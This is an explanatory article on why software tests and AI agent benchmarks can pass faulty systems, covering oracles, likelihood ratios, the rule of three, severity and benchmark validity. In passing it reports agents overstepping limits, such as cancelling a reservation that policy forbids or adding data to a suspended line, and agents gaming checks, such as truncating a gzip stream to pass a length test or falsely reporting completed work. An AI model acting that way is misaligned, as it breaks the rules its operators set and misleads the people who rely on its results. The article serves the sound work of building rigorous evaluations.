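# How tests and evaluations can pass a faulty system, and how to find out

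## What a test consists of, and three ways a faulty program can pass

Software testing means running a program on selected inputs and judging the results, usually to find faults before users do. A fault, or bug, is a mistake in a program that makes it behave wrongly on at least some inputs. Developers rerun their tests whenever they change the code, and many teams release a new version automatically once every test passes. Researchers and companies test AI systems in much the same way. They give a model a set of tasks, grade what it does and report the share it got right. The set of tasks is called a benchmark, and the whole process is called an evaluation, or "eval".

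People use test results to decide whether to ship code, which model to buy, and whether a model is safe enough to release. Yet a program with a serious fault can pass every test its developers wrote. Looking at the parts of a test helps explain how.

### The parts of a test

An online shop has a rule that orders of 50 euros or more ship free and smaller orders have a 5-euro shipping fee. A function in the shop's code receives the order total and returns the fee. A tester picks a total, runs the function and compares the returned fee with the one the rule requires. *Faults, Errors, Failures*, a set of university course slides (Praphamontripong, 2026), defines a test case as input values and expected results.

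In practice, a test involves more than an input and an answer. The function may also read the customer's record, the currency setting or a table of vouchers, and a change in any of them can change the fee. The prepared inputs, data, state and stand-in components with which a test runs are called its fixture. A mock is a stand-in that returns answers chosen by the test's author, such as a fake currency service with one fixed exchange rate. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, a survey of the field by Barr, Harman and colleagues, makes no sharp division between explicit inputs and the test's surroundings. It uses "stimulus" for both, including configuration settings, the contents of database tables and the state of devices.

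A test then needs a way to decide whether the output is right, called the test oracle. Barr and colleagues trace the term to a 1978 paper by William Howden. The oracle may be an expected value ("the fee is 0"), a general rule, a reference program, a person, or a language model acting as judge. It usually examines only part of the program's behaviour, which Staats, Whalen and Heimdahl (2011) call the "oracle data" in *Programs, Tests, and Oracles*. If the oracle data is the fee on the checkout page, the test will pass when that fee is correct, even if the invoice in the database shows a different amount.

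The last part is the harness, the software that runs the tests, collects the outputs and computes the verdict. Python programmers commonly use one called pytest.

An AI benchmark has the same parts under other names. Chen (2026), in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, matches them to the parts of tau-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service. The system under test is an agent, a language model that acts through software tools, for instance by looking up and changing orders. Another language model plays the customer, generating the input during the conversation. Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* supplies most of the everyday vocabulary.

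| Part of a test | In the shop | In an agent benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Input | An order total | The task, including the simulated customer's messages |
| Fixture | Customer record, vouchers, currency setting | The environment: database, tools, policy document |
| Program | The fee function | The agent: a model plus its agent harness, the software that lets it use tools |
| Oracle | The expected fee | The grader, or reward function |
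| Harness | pytest | The evaluation harness, which runs tasks, records them and adds up scores |
| Result | Pass or fail | A score, often the share of tasks passed |

Unlike a fee function, which returns the same fee each time, an agent may succeed at a task on Monday and fail it on Tuesday, so evaluators run several attempts, or trials, per task. A grader could also examine two things that an agent produces. Anthropic calls them the transcript, the record of everything the agent wrote and did, and the outcome, the state of the environment at the end. An agent can write that it has booked a flight when the database holds no reservation, and a grader that reads only the closing message will pass the agent.

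The parts can also interfere with one another, as when the oracle changes the fixture before the harness reads it. Chen found that tau-bench's reward function builds its expected answer by resetting the database and replaying the reference solution in it, then leaves the database in that state. The value it returns is correct, and the benchmark's own runner is unaffected. Chen's harness, however, scored each episode separately after the session had ended, so it read the reference solution's data instead of the agent's. It recorded 4,194 database passes in 4,320 episodes. When Chen replayed the agents' recorded actions on a clean database, the count fell to 2,883 and the overall success rate fell from 94.3% to 65.5%. The error affected some agents more than others, enough to change which one came out strongest.

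### Triggering a fault and detecting it

A test has two jobs to do, and it can succeed at one and fail at the other. It must run an input on which the faulty program goes wrong, and its oracle must then reject the result. Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues (2026), in *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs*, define the two steps formally. Let *f* be the faulty program, *p* the correct one and *t* a test:

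- triggered(*f*, *t*) if and only if output(*f*, *t*) ≠ output(*p*, *t*)
- detected(*f*, *t*) if and only if triggered(*f*, *t*) and output(*f*, *t*) ≠ oracle(*t*)

Here oracle(*t*) is the expected output. If the oracle is a rule or a judge, the last condition becomes "the oracle rejects the output". A test must trigger a fault to detect it, so a test suite can never detect more faults than it triggers, and it can easily detect fewer.

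Hamidi and colleagues collected 6,066 faulty programs written by language models and ran tests on them that language models had also written. The suites triggered between 32% and 39% of the faults on average, depending on the coverage measure used to choose the tests, but detected only about 1 to 2%. In nearly every case where a suite ran an input that exposed the fault, the test's assertions accepted the wrong output. The researchers had kept only hard faults, those that fewer than a quarter of the available tests would trigger, so these rates are weak evidence about ordinary bugs.

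An AI agent can also pass a test after making a change it was forbidden to make. Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, ran 2,160 customer-service episodes on tau2-bench, the successor of tau-bench. In one episode, a customer asks an airline's agent to cancel a reservation that policy does not allow it to cancel. The agent cancels it anyway, the conversation ends politely, and a language model judging the transcript passes the episode. Human annotators confirmed 11 episodes in which the agent had made a forbidden change, and the judge passed at least 10 of them, even with the policy document in its prompt. A simple rule caught all 11 by comparing whether the task called for a change to the database with whether one had taken place. To use this rule, someone must determine beforehand whether each task calls for a change.

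Eleven episodes are few, but they also show that an oracle can err in the opposite direction, by failing correct behaviour. A judge built on a stronger model passed 6 of the 11. When Im gave that judge the policy document, it correctly failed all 11, but it also failed most of the episodes in which the agent had acted correctly. Staats and colleagues call an oracle *sound* for a test if a pass implies that the program behaved correctly on that test, and *complete* if correct behaviour implies a pass. An oracle that rejects everything is sound but useless, because it rejects correct behaviour too. A pass proves the program right on the inputs tested only if the oracle is sound, though testers often leave out that condition.

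### One fault and three passing tests

Suppose that the shop's programmer wrote the fee function like this:

```
def shipping_fee(total):
    if total > 50:
        return 0
    return 5
```

The rule is "50 euros or more", so the comparison should be `>=`. The faulty function and the corrected one return the same fee for every total except 50, where the faulty one returns 5 and the corrected one returns 0. Three colleagues each write a test.

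Test A runs orders of 10, 50 and 100 euros and checks that each fee is a non-negative number. The function returns 5, 5 and 0, so the test passes. The order of 50 triggers the fault and the wrong fee appears in the output, but the check accepts it because 5 is a non-negative number. The check only tests whether a fee is possible, while the shop needs to know whether it is correct. In the terms above, the oracle is complete, since it would accept every correct fee, but it is not sound, since it also accepts this wrong one.

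Test B runs orders of 10 and 100 and compares the fees with 5 and 0. Its author took both expected fees from the rule, and both are correct. The test passes because neither order triggers the fault. The oracle is sound and complete on these orders, but the fixture is too easy. A coverage report would still show 100%, because the two orders together execute every line of the function and both outcomes of the comparison. If the shop's orders run from 0.01 to 200 euros, only one of the 20,000 possible totals triggers the fault. Real customers may hit that total much more often than this suggests, since some will add items just to reach the free-shipping limit.

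Test C runs a single order of exactly 50, which is the best possible input. But its author got the expected answer by running the program and copying the fee of 5 that it returned. The test will pass for as long as the fault remains, because it only checks that the program still returns the same fee.

All three of the shop's tests pass, yet a customer who spends 50 euros pays 5 euros too much. Adding more tests of the same kinds would not help, because a thousand more checks for non-negative fees would also pass, as would tests on a thousand orders that avoid the boundary.

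The slides by Praphamontripong list four conditions for a test to reveal a fault. The test must reach the faulty code, the fault must put the program into a wrong state, the wrong state must propagate to something observable, and the oracle must examine that observable part and reject it. The first three together amount to triggering. Test B reaches the faulty comparison twice but never produces a wrong state. Tests A and C meet the first three conditions but not the fourth.

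### Sorting tests by running them twice

Once someone has corrected the program, they can evaluate each test mechanically by running it on both the faulty version and the corrected one. The two results place every test in one of four classes, which *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis, 2026) introduced for a study of machine-written tests. A *fault-revealing* test fails on the faulty program and passes on the corrected one. A *fault-enforcing* test does the reverse. A *weak* test passes on both, and an *invalid* test fails on both.

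Tests D and E in the table fill the classes that A, B and C leave empty. The person who wrote Test D read the rule and tried the boundary. The person who wrote Test E thought that free shipping started at 75 euros.

| Test | Orders (euros) | Oracle | Triggers the fault? | Faulty program | Corrected program | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 50, 100 | Fee is not negative | Yes | Pass | Pass | Weak |
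| B | 10, 100 | Fees are 5 and 0 | No | Pass | Pass | Weak |
| C | 50 | Fee is 5 | Yes | Pass | Fail | Fault-enforcing |
| D | 50 | Fee is 0 | Yes | Fail | Pass | Fault-revealing |
| E | 60 | Fee is 5 | No | Fail | Fail | Invalid |

If a program is faulty and all its tests pass, then every one of those tests is either weak or fault-enforcing with respect to that fault. Weak tests do no direct harm beyond the confidence they inspire. Test C, which is fault-enforcing, is worse because it will fail when a programmer corrects the comparison. That failure will look just like one caused by a new fault, so a programmer in a hurry may well undo the correction.

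Tests A and B are in the same class but need different repairs. Test A already has the right order and needs a stricter oracle, while test B has a good oracle and needs an order of 50. Two verdicts alone are not enough to tell these cases apart; one also has to compare the outputs of the two programs.

The classes also depend on the fault. If the function charged 5 euros on every order, Test B would be fault-revealing, and Test A would catch a sign error that returned −5. A test is therefore weak against particular faults, not in general. The method also needs a corrected program, which a team does not have while the fault is unknown. One way around this is to plant small faults in the existing program.

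### What the early theory settled

In *Notes on Structured Programming*, Dijkstra (1970) considered a hardware circuit that multiplies two 27-bit integers. Trying all 2^54 possible multiplications, at some tens of microseconds each, would take more than 10,000 years. A tester can therefore try only a negligible fraction of them and may miss whole classes of critical cases. Dijkstra concluded that testing can be used to show the presence of bugs, "but never to show their ...". He was criticizing testing that treats the program as a closed box, although people often quote the remark as a case against testing in general. His remedy was to build programs whose structure allows a convincing argument that they are correct.

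In *Toward a theory of test data selection*, Goodenough and Gerhart (1975) proved that tests can show the absence of errors if the rule for choosing inputs meets two conditions. The rule is *reliable* if all the input sets that satisfy it lead to the same verdict. It is *valid* if, whenever the program contains an error, at least one such set exposes it. To see why these conditions are enough, suppose the rule meets both and one set of inputs passes, but the program is wrong. Some other set must fail because the rule is valid, and since the rule is also reliable, every set must then fail, including the one that passed, which is a contradiction.

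In the shop, the rule "one order below 50 and one above" is reliable, because every such pair passes, but it is not valid. The rule "any two orders" is valid, because some pairs include 50, but it is not reliable. The rule "always include an order of exactly 50" is both reliable and valid for this fault. To know that a rule has both properties, a tester must already know a good deal about where the errors could be. Goodenough and Gerhart also showed by example that exercising every statement, or even every path through a program, is not usually enough. Test B is a small example of this.

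The theorem assumes that someone can tell a right output from a wrong one, as does much of the theory that followed. Staats and colleagues point out that a framework by Gourlay, on which later work built, required only that a correct program pass, so an oracle that passes everything meets the requirement. They also give a small program for which the better choice of inputs depends on the oracle. In each round, the program should output the number it received in the round before, but a fault doubles that number. If the oracle checks only the output, one-round tests never catch the fault, because the program has not yet output the wrong number, while a single two-round test with random inputs catches it 99% of the time. If the oracle also checks the stored number, the full set of one-round tests always catches the fault. So a claim that one set of inputs is stronger than another means little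 unless the oracle is specified.

In 1982, Elaine Weyuker called a program non-testable if no oracle exists for it, or if working out the right answer is too laborious to be practical. Many scientific programs are non-testable because people write them to find answers they don't already know. A customer-service agent in daily use can be non-testable too. Im notes that a live customer request, unlike a benchmark task, doesn't come with a reference answer. Companies instead have a language model read the transcript and decide whether the agent handled the request correctly.

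## Calculate how much a pass tells you

Suppose the shop's programmers have rewritten the fee function and, based on their past work, estimate a 70% chance that the new version is correct. The function then passes a test. How much that estimate should rise depends on how often correct programs pass the test and how often faulty ones do.

### The likelihood ratio of a pass

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, gives the new figure. The vertical bar means "given":

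P(correct | pass) = P(pass | correct) × P(correct) / P(pass)

The same formula holds with "faulty" in place of "correct". Dividing one by the other removes P(pass) and leaves a simpler rule:

P(correct | pass) / P(faulty | pass) = [P(correct) / P(faulty)] × [P(pass | correct) / P(pass | faulty)]

The odds after the test equal the odds before it multiplied by the last fraction, which statisticians call the likelihood ratio. If this ratio is 1, correct and faulty programs pass equally often, so a pass gives no information about whether the program is correct.

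A 70% chance that a program is correct means odds of 7 to 3, or 2.33. Suppose a correct program passes 98% of the time, because a timeout or a mistake in the test occasionally fails it. If the test is weak against nearly every fault, and faulty programs pass 95% of the time, a pass multiplies the odds by 0.98/0.95 = 1.03 and raises the 70% to about 71%. If faulty programs pass only 20% of the time, a pass multiplies the odds by 4.9 and raises the 70% to about 92%.

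The base-2 logarithm of the ratio gives the evidence in bits, and each bit doubles the odds. Bits are convenient because they can be added across tests if the results are independent once you know whether the program is correct. On that assumption, the team would need about 51 weak tests to match the strict one.

| Tests passed | P(pass all, correct) | P(pass all, faulty) | Ratio | Bits | 70% becomes |
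|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One weak test | 98% | 95% | 1.03 | 0.04 | 71% |
| One strict test | 98% | 20% | 4.9 | 2.3 | 92% |
| Ten weak tests, independent misses | 82% | 60% | 1.36 | 0.45 | 76% |
| Ten weak tests that all miss the same faults | about 98% | about 95% | 1.03 | 0.04 | 71% |

Ten tests that all avoid an order of exactly 50 euros belong in the last row, and most real suites fall between the last two rows. Shared blind spots also limit how much confidence more testing can give. *Skeleton Coding* (2026), a paper on controlling the programs that AI agents write, proves that if some wrong programs pass every available test, there may be a level of confidence that no finite suite can reach. In the shop, suppose that half of the 30% chance of a fault comes from faults that no test of the team's kind would trigger. Even if unlimited testing ruled out all the others, the chance of correctness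 would rise only to 0.70/0.85, or about 82%.

The ratio can also fall below 1. Every correct function fails test C, which expects a fee of 5 euros on an order of 50, so a pass proves that the function is wrong. *CVeDRL* (2026) applies Bayes' rule to tests that a language model wrote and that may expect wrong answers, and looks for the condition under which a pass makes a program more likely to be correct. By the formula above, the condition is that correct programs pass the test more often than faulty ones.

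That can fail in practice. *B4* (2024), a method for choosing among generated programs, gives a wrong program separate probabilities of passing correct and incorrect tests. If 60% of a suite's tests are correct, a correct program passes a randomly chosen test 60% of the time. A wrong program that passes 70% of the correct tests and 90% of the incorrect ones, perhaps because one model wrote both the code and the tests, passes 78% of the time. A pass on a randomly chosen test then lowers the probability that the program is correct from 70% to about 64%.

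### Why the starting belief matters

The probability that a program is correct depends on the odds before testing as well as on the likelihood ratio, so mistaking the ratio for the probability can lead to a large error. Bertolino and Strigini (1996), in *On the use of testability measures for dependability assessment*, give the example of 10,000 programs, of which 200 are perfect, and a series of tests that a faulty program has a 5% chance of passing. About 490 of the 9,800 faulty programs pass along with the 200 perfect ones, so a program that passes has only a 200/690, or 29%, chance of being perfect. Earlier authors would have claimed "95% confidence" that such a program was free of faults. The tests did multiply the odds that it was perfect by 20, but only from 1 to 49 to 20 to 49.

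In the other example, programmers known to be incompetent write one program, the best company in the field writes another, and both programs pass the same few tests. The confidence level is the same for both, although nobody would trust them equally.

How much evidence is enough depends on how bad a mistake would be. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, derives the threshold from how much worse it is to release an unsafe model than to delay a release unnecessarily. For the shop, if shipping a faulty function is 20 times as bad as waiting, the team should ship once the odds of correctness reach 20 to 1. Starting from odds of 7 to 3, the team needs a likelihood ratio of about 8.6, or 3.1 bits. The function would have to pass two independent strict tests to provide that much evidence, because one is not enough.

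### What 300 runs without a failure establish

A fee function can reasonably be perfect, but a large program or a language model almost certainly has some faults, so it is more useful to ask how often it fails. If it fails on a fraction *p* of inputs, the chance of *n* independent runs without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is close to 3/*n* because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. By this "rule of three", 300 runs without a failure give 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%.

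The rule is familiar in medicine, where *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons who read of a complication rate of zero or had not yet had a serious complication themselves. For exact counts, *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, gives 29 clean trials for a bound of 10%, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. These bounds have 95% confidence, meaning that if the true rate were at or above the bound, a clean run would happen at most one time in 20.

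The bound holds only for inputs drawn the same way as the test inputs. Suppose the shop's team tests the original faulty function on 300 totals picked at random from the 20,000 possible ones. The run will miss the order of exactly 50 euros about 98.5% of the time, and the team can then truthfully report a failure rate below 1% on random totals. But if 5% of customers top up their baskets to exactly 50 euros, the function overcharges all of them. Kaur points out that, in an extreme case, the harmful inputs could be almost absent from the test distribution and make up almost all of real use. Without some assumption that links the test distribution to real use, a clean run places no limit on failures in use.

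The arithmetic also assumes that the oracle rejects every wrong output. If it rejects only half of them, 300 clean runs bound the failure rate below 2% instead of 1%. Test A's oracle accepts any fee that is not negative, so it gives no bound on overcharging.

The runs are also not always independent. Benchmark authors often write prompts in families that share a template, and a model that handles one prompt in a family tends to handle the rest. Kaur suggests a standard correction, which is to divide the number of prompts by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the size of a family and ρ is the correlation within it. With families of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so 520 prompts carry roughly as much information as 153 independent ones.

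The count must also start after the last change to the program. Bertolino and Strigini point out that reliability testing has to begin again after someone fixes a fault, because nobody can be sure that the fix worked. A related problem arises when developers know the test in advance. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) allows for developers who have already calibrated a system to pass the test. In that case, you would expect a mediocre system to pass as well as a good one.

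A reported "0%" is hard to interpret on its own. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined zero and near-zero results published by AI developers. OpenAI's came from repeated attempts at a single task, while Anthropic's counted tasks, each attempted 30 times. Neither count can be used directly in a formula that assumes independent trials.

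Even in a well-designed test, a run with no failures provides little evidence about rare failures. Kaur asks how well zero harmful answers to 520 prompts, the size of the AdvBench safety benchmark, distinguish a given harm rate from half that rate. Such a result provides 3.8 bits of evidence for a rate of 0.5% over 1%, but only 0.38 bits for 0.05% over 0.1%, and almost none for 0.005% over 0.01%.

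### Severe tests

Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, gives similar advice without using a starting belief. In *Severe Testing*, Mayo (2025) says that data support a claim only if they agree with it and there was a high probability that the claim would not have passed so well if it were false. She calls this probability the severity of the test.

For a simple pass, the severity is 1 − P(pass | faulty), which is 5% for the weak test above and 80% for the strict one. For a claim about a failure rate, the severity comes from the same formula as the rule of three. After 300 clean runs, the claim that the failure rate is below 1% passes with a severity of 1 − 0.99^300, or 95%, while the claim that it is below 0.1% passes with a severity of only 26%. The claim that there are no faults passes with almost no severity, because a program that fails once in a billion runs would almost certainly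 have produced the same result. Dijkstra's remark that testing can't show the absence of bugs describes this limiting case.

Severity and Bayes' rule therefore agree that a pass is weak evidence if faulty programs usually pass. The Bayesian calculation uses a starting probability and both pass rates to give the probability that the program is correct. Severity measures how well a test has probed a claim, without using a starting probability or giving the probability that the program is correct. The incompetents' program and the best company's would get the same severity. Mayo would not count this as a defect, because the tests were equally searching.

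The sharper disagreement is over what "false" includes. In *A Bayesian perspective on severity* (2022), van Dongen, Sprenger and Wagenmakers argue that nobody can say how stringent a test is without naming an alternative. A single white swan is enough to favour "90% of swans are white" over "all swans are black", but it hardly distinguishes the 90% claim from "fewer than 80% are white". They propose to measure severity by how strongly a test can be expected to favour one of the competing hypotheses over the other. Mayo objects, using the same example, that the white swan makes the 90% claim look infinitely better than "all swans are black" while ruling out almost none of the other ways the 90% claim could be false.

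Mayo's warning applies directly to AI evaluations. One refusal disproves the hypothesis that a model complies with every harmful request, but it is almost no evidence that the model complies with fewer than 1% of them. This problem comes from the choice of rival hypothesis, though, and a Bayesian can avoid it by spreading the starting belief over every possible compliance rate. Mayo accepts that the problem concerns tests that compare two hypotheses, not Bayesian inference in general.

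They also disagree about whether it matters how the data were collected. Suppose a faulty agent passes a task on 20% of its attempts, and its developer runs it up to five times and reports only the first pass. The agent will earn a reported pass 67% of the time, and the ratio drops from 4.9 to about 1.5. A Bayesian who knew about the reruns would make the same correction. But if the developer publishes every attempt, many Bayesians hold that the stopping rule no longer matters, because only the probability of the observed data counts. Mayo replies that it does matter, since someone who keeps sampling until the result looks good can be nearly certain of getting such a result.

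The Bayesian account is better for deciding whether to ship, because it produces a probability that the team can weigh against the consequences of a wrong decision. Severity suits a published claim, because readers will start from different beliefs. Both depend on knowing how often a faulty program would have passed.

### Estimating how often faulty programs pass

The direct way to measure how often faulty programs pass is to run the tests on programs known to be faulty and count the passes. A team can use old versions whose bugs it has since fixed, or plant small faults in the current version. Bertolino and Strigini include the oracle in their measurement by asking how often a test *rejects* a faulty program, since a program can go wrong in a test without anyone noticing.

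Some of the studies already described include such figures. For instance, the hard faults that Hamidi and colleagues collected got past the machine-written suites 98 to 99% of the time. Even if correct programs always passed, a pass from one of these suites would give at most 0.03 bits of evidence against faults of that kind.

For AI models, Kaur recommends using a positive control, which means measuring how often the evaluation procedure brings out a dangerous capability in a reference model known to have it. Kaur says laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report this rate. Evaluators also need to know how often the procedure gives a positive result on an acceptable model, because a pass provides no evidence if the two rates are equal. For example, if a red-teaming campaign, which tries to provoke harmful output, succeeds 90% of the time against unsafe models and 10%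 of the time against acceptable ones, finding nothing provides 3.17 bits of evidence that the model is acceptable.

These estimates also have sampling error. Im's stronger judge, when given the policy document, passed none of the 11 episodes with a forbidden change, but by the exact form of the rule of three, its true pass rate on such episodes could be as high as 24%. Since it also passed fewer than half of the correct episodes, the data cannot establish a likelihood ratio above about 2.

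### Faults that nobody has thought of

P(pass | faulty) is hard to estimate because it is an average over all the faults a program might have, weighted by how probable each one is, and nobody has a list of those faults. Bertolino and Strigini largely concede this. They think planted faults can represent real ones in small procedures, but that large, mature systems fail through subtle mismatches between modules, which are hard to imitate. Debugging makes the estimate harder still, because it removes the easiest faults first and leaves ones that are harder to detect than the team's records suggest.

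One response is to calculate with a pessimistic figure. Suppose that the strict test's 20% was measured on planted faults, and that half of the real risk lies in other kinds of fault, which the test always misses. Faulty programs then pass 60% of the time, and a pass raises the 70% to 79% instead of 92%. If the team would still ship at 79%, it can do so without knowing the true figure. Otherwise, it has learned that its decision depends on how well the planted faults represent real ones.

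The rule of three also avoids this problem, since it counts failures regardless of their cause. However, it doesn't estimate the chance of meeting a *new* kind of failure once some have appeared. Ecologists have a similar problem when they estimate how likely the next animal is to belong to a species they haven't yet seen. The Good–Turing estimate of that probability, published in 1953, is the share of observations whose species has appeared exactly once. If 1,000 test sessions with an agent reveal 30 kinds of failure that each occurred once, the chance that the next session shows a new kind is about 3%.

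*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays et al., 2026) turns this idea into a rule for when to stop testing. The rule is based on a gambler who bets, before each session, that it will show no new kind of failure. To test whether the chance of a new kind is below 10%, the simplest version of the bet multiplies the gambler's money by 1.1 after a session with nothing new and by 0.1 after a session with something new. If the true chance stays at 10% or more, the game doesn't favour the gambler, who has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 times the original stake. Reaching that amount is therefore evidence that the chance has fallen below 10%. From the start, this takes 32 sessions in a row with nothing new, slightly more than the 29 clean trials an ordinary test requires, but testers can check the result after every session and stop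 whenever they like.

Li and colleagues tried a refined version on about 5,000 real sessions with coding agents. They had sorted the failures in these sessions into 538 kinds with the help of a language model. They needed 3,045 sessions on average to certify that the chance of a new kind of failure was below 10%. The bound held throughout the first 3,000 sessions in 97.3% of their simulated runs, compared with the guaranteed 95%.

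The guarantee does not require a list of possible failures, but the sessions must represent real use or differ from it in a known way. Someone must also be able to recognise a failure and tell whether it is new. A kind of failure that the oracle always accepts is never counted. The method also gives every failure the same weight, so a new kind that occurs once in 100,000 sessions barely affects the bound, even if it deletes a customer's database.

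## Compare the question the test asks with the one the system will face

Before running its tests on faulty programs, a team can look for weak tests by reading each one and trying to describe a faulty system that would pass it. A test is weak if this takes only a minute and someone might really build such a system.

### Write down the claim, the use and the pass condition

The comparison has four steps. For the shop's Test A, they go like this:

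1. Write down the claim you want to make if the system passes. Here it is "customers pay the fee that the rule requires".
2. Write down the conditions of use. Orders run from 0.01 to 200 euros, and perhaps 5% of customers top up their baskets to exactly 50.
3. Write down the exact condition under which the test passes, and take it from the test's code instead of its name. Test A might have the name `test_fee_is_correct`, but it passes whenever the fees on orders of 10, 50 and 100 euros are zero or more.
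4. Look for a system that meets the pass condition and fails the claim in use. A function that charges everyone 500 euros will do.

Test B expects a fee of 5 on an order of 10 and a fee of 0 on an order of 100. Finding a faulty function that passes it takes slightly longer, but one that gives free shipping only from 99 euros would pass. When looking for such faulty programs, it helps to start with ones that do no work, such as one that always returns the same answer, and then try ones with mistakes that a competent programmer makes.

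No finite test can fully satisfy the fourth step, because a program could store the right answers to the tested inputs. The tester therefore has to judge how likely such a program is. The shop's programmer is unlikely to write a table of the tested totals, but could easily confuse two comparison signs. A coding agent that can see the tests and was rewarded in training for passing tests might well write such a table.

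The team can repair a mismatch by making the test stricter, or by keeping the test and making a smaller claim. Test A supports the smaller claim that the shop never pays customers to accept a delivery. It also helps to run the fourth step in reverse and look for a correct system that fails the test. For example, a test that compares the fee with the text "0" would reject a correct function that returns "0.00".

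### Five common substitutions

A weak test usually checks something easier than the claim itself. For example, it may check that an output is present or has roughly the right form, instead of checking that it is correct. *TESTJACK* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding task that required storing snapshots in compressed form. The tests only compared the length of the compressed data with a baseline. One agent's program shortened a valid gzip stream by cutting off its end, and it passed even though what remained was no longer a gzip stream. A test that decompressed the result would have caught this.

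A test may also cover only part of a job while people read the result as covering the whole. MedAgentBench tests agents on a simulated system of patient records. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) found that when an agent sends a request to change a record, the software reports that it has executed the request but doesn't change the record. The grader checks only whether the request had the right contents. MedAgentBench's designers had documented this simplification in their paper. The test is good enough to support the claim that an agent can compose a correct request, but not that it can keep records up to date, since a real hospital system may refuse a request and the agent would have to notice.

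An agent can reach the right end state while breaking the required procedure. A refund that reaches the right customer without an identity check may look the same in the database as one that followed the rules. In the telecom tasks of tau2-bench, one tool adds mobile data to a customer's phone line. According to its description, the line must be active, but the code that enforces this was commented out. Bellibatlu and colleagues constructed 1,120 runs that add data to a suspended line, and the grader rewarded every one. When they repaired the tool so that it refused, the grader failed the runs. The benchmark's reference solutions never use the tool this way, so the experiment shows that the grader can reward this violation, but not how often agents have been rewarded for it. Procedural violations seem to be common elsewhere. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues,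 2026) cites a study by Cao, Driouich and Thomas that found them in 27% to 78% of agents' reported successes.

The fourth substitution is testing one case in place of a whole class of cases. *From Benchmark Data To Applicable Program Repair* (Chandramohan, Jancic and colleagues at Oracle Labs, 2025) examines machine-written repairs that had passed a standard benchmark's tests. One fault was in a Java library that turns text into numbers. The correct repair returns a whole-number type for text such as "4" and a decimal type for "4.5". The relevant tests tried only "4.5", so they accepted a repair that turned every number into a decimal.

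Finally, an average can hide the worst case. The shop's faulty function is right for 99.995% of possible totals, but customers aim for the one it gets wrong. With agents, the average may also hide how much results vary between attempts. Sediqin and colleagues ran five agents repeatedly on 108 professional tasks. Depending on the agent, 18% to 46% of the tasks moved between bands (pass, partial credit or fail) over five runs. A benchmark that records a single run can give the same pass to an agent that succeeds once in five attempts and to one that always succeeds. The researchers also checked whether the grader's verdict stayed the same on a second run, whether the agent had computed its answer and whether it had reported its work truthfully. Only 19 of 84 recorded passes cleared all four checks.

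### Task validity and outcome validity

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, turned this kind of comparison into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist. It divides the path from an agent's ability to its score into two links. A benchmark has *task validity* if an agent can succeed at a task if and only if it has the ability that the task is supposed to measure. It has *outcome validity* if the evaluation reports a success if and only if the agent succeeded. Each "if and only if" can fail in two directions:

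| | Undeserved credit | Undeserved failure |
|---|---|---|
| Task validity | A shortcut lets an agent succeed without the ability | A capable agent cannot complete the task |
| Outcome validity | The grader accepts a wrong result | The grader rejects a right result |

CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit known weaknesses in websites, gave both kinds of undeserved credit. In one attack, the agent has to trick a web application into contacting a forbidden server. Zhu and colleagues became suspicious because agents passed every time, and found that an agent could contact the server directly from inside the same network. Closing this shortcut lowered success rates by 10 percentage points.

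In another attack, the agent has to make a database pause whenever a guess about its contents is right, and then infer the contents from the delays. The grader looked for the command SLEEP in the database's log. A query can contain that command without the database executing it, so an agent could pass by putting it anywhere in the query. This inflated success rates by 32.5 percentage points.

Some systems also failed undeservedly. In OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, 13 of the 46 problems in the Chrome section no longer worked because websites had changed since the benchmark's release. This made one agent's score in that section 28 points too low.

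Zhu and colleagues drew up the checklist after studying 17 widely used benchmarks and applied it to ten of them. Seven had flaws in task validity, including tau-bench, which gave credit for empty responses. Seven had flaws in outcome validity. KernelBench, for example, checks programs for graphics processors against a reference, using random numbers as input, but always arranges the numbers in the same shape and memory layout. Many programs that passed would fail on other shapes or layouts, and the benchmark overstated the share of correct programs by about 31 percentage points. All ten benchmarks fell short on the third part of the checklist, which covers reporting, and eight came with no acknowledgement of weaknesses in their design or implementation.

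A checklist only helps with flaws its authors thought of. Bellibatlu and colleagues point out that this checklist has no category for a tool that misreports its own effects, such as the one in MedAgentBench. The four steps above do not depend on such categories, although they require more imagination.

A benchmark can also have sound tasks and a sound grader but fail to measure the ability it is named for. Psychologists use the term *construct validity* for whether a test measures the trait it claims to measure. An intelligence test full of rare words, for example, may measure schooling instead. The same question applies to benchmarks of "reasoning" or "software engineering", and Bellibatlu and colleagues cite a review that examined it across 445 language-model benchmarks. Zhu and colleagues want benchmark developers to specify the ability they intend to measure and explain why their tasks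 measure it. An agent that repairs faults in a dozen Python projects has shown only that it can do so in those projects, so a claim that it is skilled at software engineering needs a further argument covering design work, other languages and unpublished code.

### How SWE-bench grades a patch

Those Python projects are the source of SWE-bench, a 2023 benchmark of coding agents. It contains 2,294 problem reports and feature requests, known as issues, each paired with the pull request that resolved it. A pull request is a proposed code change that a project's maintainers review before merging it.

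An agent receives the text of the issue and the code from before the fix, and writes a patch. The harness applies the patch and runs two sets of tests that the agent has not seen. The first set fails on the old code and passes once the issue is resolved. The second set passes both before and after the fix, and is used to check that the patch hasn't broken the rest of the program. The patch succeeds if it passes every test in both sets. In 2024, OpenAI had software developers review the tasks and published 500 of the better ones as SWE-bench Verified.

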